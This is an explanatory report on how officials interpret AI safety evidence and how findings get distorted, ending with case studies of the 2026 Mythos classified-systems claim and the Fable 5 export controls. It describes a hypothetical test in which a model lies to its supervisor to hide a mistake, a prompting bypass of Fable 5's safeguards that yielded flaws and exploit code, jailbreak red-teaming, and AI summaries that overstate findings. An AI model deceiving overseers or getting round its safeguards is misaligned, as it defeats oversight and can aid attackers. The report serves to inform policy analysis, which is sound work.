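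Officials reasonably want programmes with large effects, but respondents gave a large effect about the same credit whatever method had produced it. They also rated studies with large effects as better conducted, by a third of a standard deviation, and as more likely to apply elsewhere, by about half as much. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. This is the closest these experiments come to observing overgeneralization directly, because respondents inferred from a result's size that it would hold elsewhere. Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part. If they were unusually interested in evidence, other officials may pay even less attention to method.

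Some research finds officials more attentive to how researchers got their results. *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) found that US state and local education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own. In another experiment, an extra 1% of impact raised government policymakers' valuation of a programme by only about 0.33%. The figure rose to about 0.53% when the researchers put programmes side by side or combined several aspects of their impact into one measure, which suggests that policymakers respond weakly to impact partly because programmes are hard to compare.

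### Results that conflict with an official's politics

Comparing test results often requires working out proportions. A model that fails 30 of 3,000 tests has a better record than one that fails five of 100, though it has more failures. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) describes a survey, answered by 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the British government's development department, that included a problem of this type. One version showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. The groups differed in size, so respondents had to compare proportions, and the easy shortcuts led to the wrong answer. 65% answered correctly. When the same numbers described whether a higher minimum wage had raised the incomes of the poor, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing.

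The skin-cream study was described as an experiment and the minimum-wage study was not, but the gap in accuracy remained when the researchers controlled for how highly respondents rated the study. Better evidence of political bias comes from comparing respondents who saw the same question. People with extreme views on income inequality were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the minimum-wage table correctly when it contradicted their views. In the skin-cream version, those views made no difference. Staff with economics degrees did better overall, but switching to the minimum-wage version lowered their accuracy about as much as everyone else's.

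In one experiment, 954 Danish city councillors saw invented figures on how satisfied people were with two schools or two road-maintenance providers, and had to say which did better. When the providers had neutral labels, between 73% and 77% of councillors got it right. Others saw the same figures with one provider labelled public and the other private, a contested issue in Danish local politics. Councillors whose convictions most strongly matched the figures were right 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 38% to 61% for those whose convictions most strongly clashed with them. Danish citizens showed a bias of similar size.

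In a third experiment, the researchers gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures that all favoured the same provider. The bias grew with more evidence, although the researchers had expected it to shrink. When the private provider did better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents widened from 28 to 50 percentage points, mainly because supporters read the longer tables more accurately while opponents hardly improved. When the public provider did better, the growth in bias was not statistically significant. Adding evidence to a system card may therefore do little to help readers who dislike its conclusion interpret it accurately.

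Asking politicians to explain their reasoning may not help much either. Christensen and Moynihan required Danish local politicians and members of the public to justify how they had read information about public services. This reduced bias among the public, but the politicians were more resistant. Christensen and Moynihan suspect that the job itself causes this resistance, because the members of the public who benefited most were those most interested in politics, who might be expected to resemble politicians.

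Discussion has produced mixed results. Banuri and colleagues repeated their experiment with 81 British government economists, who answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the table rose by 12%, though some of this may have come from seeing the problem twice. Discussion did not reduce a second bias, about risk. In the main survey, staff chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would save 4,000 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Only 22% took the gamble when the question described lives saved, compared with 65% when it described deaths. The wording swayed pairs of economists as much as individuals, perhaps because this problem has no correct answer for one partner to point out.

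### Stories compared with expert information

Stories about AI engaged US state legislators about as well as expert information did, in the closest test on AI of whether a vivid account of one incident influences legislators more than expert analysis. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe the experiment in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices. The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that some emails contained a story, some expert information and some only background on the organization.

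The experiment measured whether an email got legislators' attention, not whether they understood the evidence or judged it correctly. The stories and the expert information also differed in content, rather than presenting the same finding in two ways. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a legislator would respond to an alarming transcript and to a table of failure rates from the same test. It does count against the idea that only anecdotes get legislators' attention on a technical subject.

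Many legislators may never see a lab's safety demonstration themselves. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* describes research on legislators who join a new committee mid-term. Colleagues who usually co-sponsor bills with them start to vote with them more often on that committee's subject. If AI policy works the same way, one committee member's reading of a demonstration could decide the votes of several others.

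### How well the findings carry over to AI

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which legislators or civil servants read AI test results or watched a demonstration. Stanford HAI writes that mismatches between tests and claims are already causing misguided policy decisions, but its evidence is an analysis of a benchmark, not a study of officials. The experiments in this section come from other fields, so any conclusion about AI drawn from them is an inference.

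Officials' neglect of precision is probably the finding that best carries over to AI safety demonstrations. It appeared in quite different tasks, among Brazilian mayors and American local officials and, less clearly, in Vivalt and Coville's survey. AI reports make the problem worse because they seldom give the number of trials.

The effect of unfamiliarity with AI on officials is less certain. In Vivalt and Coville's data, people who knew a type of programme well generally changed their views less in response to new results. Online workers, who knew the programmes least, changed their views more than the professionals did. An official with no settled view of AI might therefore change position substantially after one demonstration. But the policymakers in the same survey were confident about programmes they knew little about, and an official with a firm but uninformed view of AI could be as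 hard to persuade as a well-informed one.

Development officials can often wait for another study. Vivalt and Coville treat six studies as typical for a topic that has more than one, but the biases they simulated persisted even as the number of studies approached 50. A minister deciding about a new AI model may have only one set of results, and the developer may have changed the model by the time others repeat the tests. Any undue influence from a striking first result then has less chance to fade.

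Good news is also harder to define for AI than for an aid experiment, where it means that the programme works. A minister who wants hospitals to adopt a model will welcome a clean safety test, while an official who has spent years warning about AI may prefer a failed one. If officials do favour results they hope for, the bias could leave one department reassured and another alarmed.

Political bias depends on whether AI becomes a party issue. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, though later developments have put that in doubt. If AI does become a party issue, the Danish results suggest that a label such as "Chinese model", or the name of a company that one party dislikes, could affect how accurately a politician reads the numbers beside it.

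None of these experiments varied whether the people reporting a result stood to gain from it. Hjort and colleagues presented their research through a municipal association that the mayors trusted, and they caution that officials might respond differently to other sources. AI labs report on products they want to sell. Officials may discount such reports heavily or hardly at all, and researchers could test this by presenting the same result under a lab's name and under a government institute's.

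## How a finding changes as it is retold

The officials in those experiments read the results themselves. In practice, an official usually gets an AI test result after several people have rewritten it, each making it shorter and writing for a different reader.

Suppose a lab stages a scenario in which a model can hide a mistake from its supervisor, and runs it 200 times. The test log records that the model was instructed to protect its project at all costs and lied in 12 runs, and that the lab's previous model lied in 16. In the system card, the lab describes the instructions and reports a rate of 6%, against 8% for the older model. It adds that with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 10%, so the two models may not differ.

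The card's summary has room for one sentence: "In some test runs, the model deceived its supervisor." It leaves out the instructions, the comparison, the rate and the uncertainty. The press release says the model "can deceive". A legislative aide writes in a memo that the model deceives its supervisors, and the legislator tells a committee that AI models deceive the people in charge of them. Nobody in this chain made anything up, but the committee has no way of knowing that the new model lied slightly less often than the old one.

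Reassuring results lose the same details when they are retold. If the model had lied in none of the 200 runs, the speaker might have said that the lab had stopped its models from lying. But by the rule of three, zero lies in 200 runs would still be compatible with a model that lies 1.5% of the time.

A finding can lose its qualifications in the lab's own report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. Three days after publishing it, the company revised it to clarify that its red team had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. It also narrowed some statements about risk from all future alignment failures to failures like those it had seen in this model. An aide who had already written a memo from the first version would have had to notice the changelog to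 correct the memo.

Labs sometimes don't publish a model's false-alarm rate. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that a model that produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. Without the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output, outsiders could not tell whether the showcased examples were typical. Even a careful aide who can restore the conditions a press release omitted cannot recover a rate that the lab never published.

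### Press releases and the news that follows

The best measurements of how findings change as they are retold come from health research, where the original paper, the press release and the news stories can be compared. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for advice that was more direct than the paper's, causal claims drawn from correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals or cells.

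Between 33% and 40% of the relevant press releases went further than the papers they described, depending on the type of exaggeration. The news mostly followed the press release. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories also overstated it, compared with 18% when the press release did not. For conclusions about humans, the figures were 86% and 10%, and for advice, 58% and 17%.

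The study is observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some papers may be easy for both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims were almost identical, at 82% and 16%. The link also held for animal research but disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect this was because of their definition of exaggeration, which would count a press officer's added warning not to eat too much chocolate.

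The evidence is mixed on whether press releases need bold claims to get coverage, as press officers might argue. In both British studies, exaggerated releases were not significantly more likely to make the news, and Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats deterred journalists. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get picked up. Press offices can also change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer overstated causal claims after the original research came out.

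A lab that turns a staged experiment into a claim about everyday use overgeneralizes in much the same way as a university press officer who turns a mouse study into a claim about people. But there is often no peer-reviewed paper to check the lab's claim against. If AI news works like health news, a policymaker's aide will catch more errors by comparing a lab's announcement with its system card than by comparing newspapers with one another.

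### Generic sentences

Linguists call "models deceive" a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". It can mean that a few models deceive or that all of them do. Maureen Callanan, a developmental psychologist, gave an example from research on young children (UC Santa Cruz, 2019). A researcher can report how the children in one study behaved, or write about "what 5-year-olds do", which implies that all children of that age behave the same way.

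Callanan, Jasmine DeJesus and two other researchers examined 1,149 psychology articles for a 2019 paper in PNAS. *Recently in the sister blog* (2020), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, reprints their summary. They found that 89% of the articles used generic statements to describe results, although 73% did not mention the participants' race. The team also showed findings to 1,578 online workers and students, who judged them more important when the wording was generic.

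Generic wording may have only a small effect on readers. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found that people read generic headlines as only slightly broader than headlines with "some", such as "Exercise helps some teens". They read past-tense headlines as no narrower than generic ones. Changing "models deceive" to "models deceived" may therefore not make readers interpret the claim more narrowly, and a careful writer would need to add "some" or a number.

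How broadly people read a generic also depends on what they know about the field. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate conclusions from psychology and medicine on a five-point scale, from applying only to the people studied to applying to everyone. Psychologists rated the generic versions about a third of a point lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about half a point lower. Scientists from other fields and humanities scholars did not differ significantly from laypeople, though these groups were small. An official with a doctorate in economics may therefore read "models deceive" as broadly as a layperson would, while the AI researcher who wrote it assumes everyone knows it refers to one experiment.

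Writers don't necessarily lose credibility by being more specific. Participants found past-tense conclusions very slightly more credible than generic ones, though they trusted conclusions with "might" or "the study suggests" less. But when asked which wording best reports a solid result, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic wording with no qualifier.

### Summaries written by AI

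Someone without time to read a long system card can ask an AI model to summarize it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it turned a quantified result into a generic claim, a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or a description into a recommendation that the original did not make.

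DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of summaries, depending on the model and the prompt. In one example, the original conclusion was that the weekly drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", though the conclusion had not mentioned safety. A similar change in a summary of a system card would reassure policymakers prematurely.

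Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled those odds compared with a plain request. Using the least random setting reduced the odds by 76%. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original articles.

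The definition of overgeneralizing is strict enough that one summary counted as an error for saying coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, when the paper had used the past tense. Few readers would be misinformed by that change. But the most common change was from a quantified result to a general statement that leaves out the rate.

The newest models in that study date from early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Peters and colleagues later tested ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and both rated scientific conclusions as broader and more credible than laypeople did. When asked to choose a wording for a result, ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic 52% of the time. This suggests the tendency persisted in later models. However, choosing a sentence is a different task from summarizing a document, and ChatGPT-5 now has successors too.

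AI summaries of legislative proceedings already circulate. Citizen Portal's *Chair frames AI as economic opportunity and national security risk* (2026) is an AI-written account of a US Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026. It carries a warning that AI makes mistakes and refers readers to the video for the full context.

### How a test of Mythos became a breach

At that hearing, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command.

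The remark referred to an exercise in which US intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, but gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The agencies have not published the results, and Rudd described them to Warner in private. The account passed from the testers to Rudd and then to Warner, possibly with others in between, before the public heard about the test.

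It isn't clear whether Warner or Rudd introduced the words "broke into". The Economist quoted Warner in an article about the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models, which began the day after the hearing. According to a copy posted by a user of the forum Hacker News, the magazine later added an update in which a US official said Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The official said Rudd had used the phrase "hours, not weeks" to describe a red-team exercise on internal networks. The official may be right, or Rudd may have spoken loosely and Warner repeated him accurately.

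The Economist's article named both Warner and Rudd, so a careful reader could see that the claim was second-hand, but it did not explain the conditions of the test. Over the weekend of 20 and 21 June, social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. This version attributed to the agency a claim it had never made in public, and presented a test as an intrusion. The wording did not get steadily worse, however. A small blog, Virtual Uncle, notes that the first viral posts included the word "test", which was missing from Warner's sentence.

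The article's author, Shashank Joshi, responded on X that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. Joshi wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that "it was a mistake not to have added caveats."

On 23 June an anonymous US official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. To exploit a flaw, an attacker has to reach the system, build an attack that works and get past any other defences. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

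Some later reports mixed the two accounts. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* cited the Associated Press and reported that Mythos had found flaws rather than exploited them. But it also said the NSA had confirmed flaws in nearly all classified systems. That claim combines the official's correction with Warner's "almost all" and attributes the result to an agency that had declined to comment. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* rejected the story of a breach but quoted Warner's words as Rudd's.

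Headlines changed the story further. The day after the official's correction, Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) still reported a hack and attributed the systems to the NSA, although Warner had said "our" systems. The headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) added that this "would explain the ban". But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), the restrictions followed a separate dispute over a reported jailbreak.

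An editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, told Straight Arrow News that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim. This is a professional judgement, not a measurement, but Gizmodo's headline is consistent with it.

| Step | What dropped out | What came in |
|---|---|---|
| Rudd to Warner, in private | Unknown | "Hours, not weeks"; the rest of the wording is unknown |
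| Warner at the hearing, 11 June | That the agencies were testing their own systems | "Broke into almost all", unless Rudd had already put it that way |
| The Economist | Nothing more, but the conditions were still missing | Nothing; it kept both names |
| Viral posts, 20–21 June | Warner's role as the source | Confirmation by the NSA, and a breach |
| Joshi's clarification, 21 June | The literal reading | Other tools and particular conditions |
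| Unnamed official, 23 June | "Almost all" | The joint test, and the difference between finding and exploiting a flaw |
| Later headlines | The difference between finding and exploiting | The NSA as owner of the systems, and a supposed reason for the ban |

### What the secrecy leaves open

Because the test is classified, the public doesn't know how many systems the agencies tested, or whether "almost all" referred to those systems or to all that exist. The agencies also haven't disclosed whether they used live networks or copies, what access Mythos had at the start, how much human experts helped, or how severe the flaws were. "Not in weeks" implies a comparison, presumably with human testers, but nobody has said who would have needed weeks or for what task.

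The correction also doesn't prove that Mythos was unable to break in. The official said only that finding the flaws within hours didn't mean exploiting them within hours, which leaves open whether Mythos exploited them later. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute rated the model as substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any it had tested before. But more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". Someone who heard only Warner's sentence would have no reason to ask whether other models could do the same.

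Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. He had already welcomed a proposal for collaborative testing of this kind in a 2 June statement (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that he introduced a bill in July to make such testing compulsory. His remark about Mythos was not an attack on Anthropic, and Virtual Uncle quotes him as adding "thank God it was Anthropic."

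The official's narrower account would have supported that argument almost as well. If a model can find flaws in classified systems within hours, a government has good reason to test it before anyone else can use it. The viral version suggested instead that an AI company's product had broken into the NSA, and it left out that the government had found the flaws by testing.

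## Private briefings and the decisions on Mythos and Fable 5 in 2026

General Rudd described the Mythos test to Senator Warner in private, so nobody else could check his description until Warner repeated it. Officials get much of their information about AI safety in private briefings. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) called it one of the first briefings of its kind for lawmakers.

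A private briefing can influence a decision more than a published report of the same test. In a small group, the presenter can answer each official's questions and learn what worries them. Usually no opposing expert is there to point out what the test omitted, and often there is no public record for critics to examine later. The officials who attend may also be able to act that day. Secrecy has a legitimate use, because it lets a lab show officials hazardous details that it could never publish. But it also means that a mistaken conclusion can become policy before anyone who would have spotted the mistake hears of it.

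### A box of test tubes at the White House

In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box to a meeting with White House officials. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe. A chemist's blog post, *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), quotes more of the Bloomberg story. Anthropic's model Claude had suggested the pathogen and given tips on buying the materials, and the MIT geneticist Kevin Esvelt had bought the synthetic DNA. Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government as he saw fit.

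The test tubes proved that an MIT professor could buy the DNA. The demonstration did not compare the chatbot with a search engine or a textbook, so it did not show how much the chatbot had helped. It also did not show that a novice could have finished the job, since the materials were not infectious without skilled laboratory work. The blogger Chemjobber complained that it is easy to fool non-scientists and that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak, and thought a university library was probably more useful to an attacker than a chatbot. This opinion was also untested, but an expert who held it could have led the officials to ask for a comparison.

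Press accounts disagree on which chatbot was involved. Bloomberg named Claude, but Dance wrote in The New York Times (*A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*) that Esvelt got the instructions from ChatGPT. Esvelt may have used both. Without a public record of the briefing, outsiders can't tell which company's model the officials thought they were hearing about.

### From the Mythos briefings to the June order

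When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more US software companies, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The companies were to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could find them with similar models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury on 7 April to warn them about Mythos and similar models (Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting). Vice President JD Vance also told the chief executives of the largest AI companies on a call that the new models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments weren't equipped to defend, and that "we all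 need to work together on this."

The call followed a White House briefing that had helped alarm Vance, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, which did not identify who gave the briefing or what evidence it contained. The date of the call is also uncertain. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call prompted by Mythos. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, puts a call with a slightly different list of executives a week before the release. If that timing is right, Vance was reacting to a model that few people outside Anthropic had been able to examine.

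Vice President Vance's position had changed considerably. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. By early May 2026 the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models and had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the expected process to the way the Food and Drug Administration clears new drugs.

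UK AISI had reached a similar view from its own tests, so the alarm did not rest on Anthropic's word alone, but it also helped Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," an unnamed official complained in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*. The official was hostile to the company, and Amodei had good reason to warn the government regardless of the dispute. Still, alarming results can help a lab too, which is relevant to officials who discount reassuring results because the lab has something to sell. The National Security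 Agency was already using Mythos despite the Pentagon's blacklist, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

The White House prepared an executive order that would let the government examine powerful models for up to 90 days before release if the companies agreed. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, attribute the cancellation largely to David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who had called Trump that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down.

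Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks then dropped the objection (Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026)). In these accounts, the period came from bargaining over how much delay the industry would accept rather than from an estimate of how long a good test takes. A private phone call helped shorten the review that a private briefing had helped put on the agenda.

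Under the order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may offer a review period of up to 30 days, or none. People often shorten this to "a 30-day review", which makes the terms sound stronger than they are. The period comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so it need not come immediately before the public launch. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Under one clause, the order's provisions on new models cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme.

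### Fable 5 from launch to return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were strong enough to release Mythos publicly. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released that day, with the hacking safeguards lifted, to a small group of partners. In Fable 5, classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

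Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". As evidence, it reported that outside testers competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about hacking, some combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test tried to bypass the classifiers.

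The announcement also included a warning that UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Three days later, in its statement on the government's directive, Anthropic repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but left out the institute's progress. Both documents were accurate, but an official who read only the later one would have thought the safeguards had held up better than they had.

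Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that week found a way to prompt it that bypassed its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software security flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it could lose money from bad news about Fable 5.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan, whose account relies on two people familiar with Amazon. Jassy called Bessent the same day and described the bypass. He also stressed a wider concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs, but the government acted against only one lab the next day.

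On Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, under threat of civil and criminal penalties. According to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions but cited laws on exporting civilian technology that foreign intelligence services could use. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 pm it had taken both models offline for everyone.

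Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build these, and Anthropic had said at the launch that they were probably impossible. Under such a standard, a single jailbreak of any kind would keep a model off the market.

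The government partly relented on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government was relying on control over who used Mythos 5 rather than on the model's refusals.

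On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on the release of these and future models, and to report malicious use. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

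### Two accounts of the bypass

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the flaw and how the company had handled it. The government's account comes mainly from an unnamed senior official who spoke to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and from a post on X by Sacks, reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and people close to it.

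| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass unlocked | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | A few simple flaws, already known, that other public models could also find |
| Who found it | Amazon and five other companies | Amazon; Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak |
| What the government told Anthropic | That Fable 5 had a serious vulnerability it should fix | No details at first, then only spoken evidence |
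| How Anthropic responded | Amodei called the risk minor and refused to fix it | The company never refused to fix anything |
| Whether officials could reach Amodei | Anthropic said Amodei was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives replied within 15 minutes |

Anthropic published more evidence than the government did. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw.

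This comparison, which Casagrande's test tubes lacked, is a good reason to doubt that Amazon's researchers had reached abilities found only in Mythos. But Anthropic ran the test on its own product, chose the other models and did not report how many attempts each one needed. The flaws may also have been too easy to find. If a small model can find a flaw, Fable 5's success in finding it does not show whether the same prompting would have worked on a much harder one. To learn that, someone would have to use the bypass on tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic wrote that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but published no such test.

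Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June it mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, and it did not mention the code showing how to exploit one of them until 30 June. The code may have been harmless, as Anthropic argued, but security officials would naturally care more about an attack a model had written than about a flaw it had noticed.

The claim that the bypass opened the model's "full cyber abilities" would need evidence from many kinds of attack, but neither the official nor the government published any. If five other companies did find the same workaround, their reports could show whether it opened more of those abilities than Amazon's report showed.

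Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the bypass and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts it was based on. It is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying, because at a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors use for repeated attempts. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

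A government cannot easily judge such a dispute without an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed a severity scale in the same post, but officials had none on 12 June. A credible company had warned them of a problem that the developer considered minor, and they had given themselves 90 minutes to decide.

### What "extraordinarily strong" and "approve" meant

The most reassuring verdict on Fable 5 in the June announcements came from CAISI, the government's testing centre, but it reached the public through Anthropic. The company wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not put the phrase in quotation marks, so the wording may be Anthropic's rather than CAISI's.

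CAISI's own judgement of Fable 5 is hard to find. The news summaries on NIST's page for the centre describe evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, but don't mention Fable 5. That doesn't prove CAISI never published its judgement, since one summary refers to joint work with UK AISI without naming a model, and the centre also does classified testing. But readers who want to know which attacks CAISI tried, for how long and with what success must rely on Anthropic's sentence.

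Even if CAISI did use those words, they describe how strong the safeguards are, perhaps compared with those of other models. Even the strongest safeguard available can have a gap that matters. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, its opinion also needs to be reconciled with the decision to restrict the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of the model's "dissemination". Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The published record doesn't show whether CAISI admired the safeguards and still reported the gap, or reached its favourable view only after 12 June.

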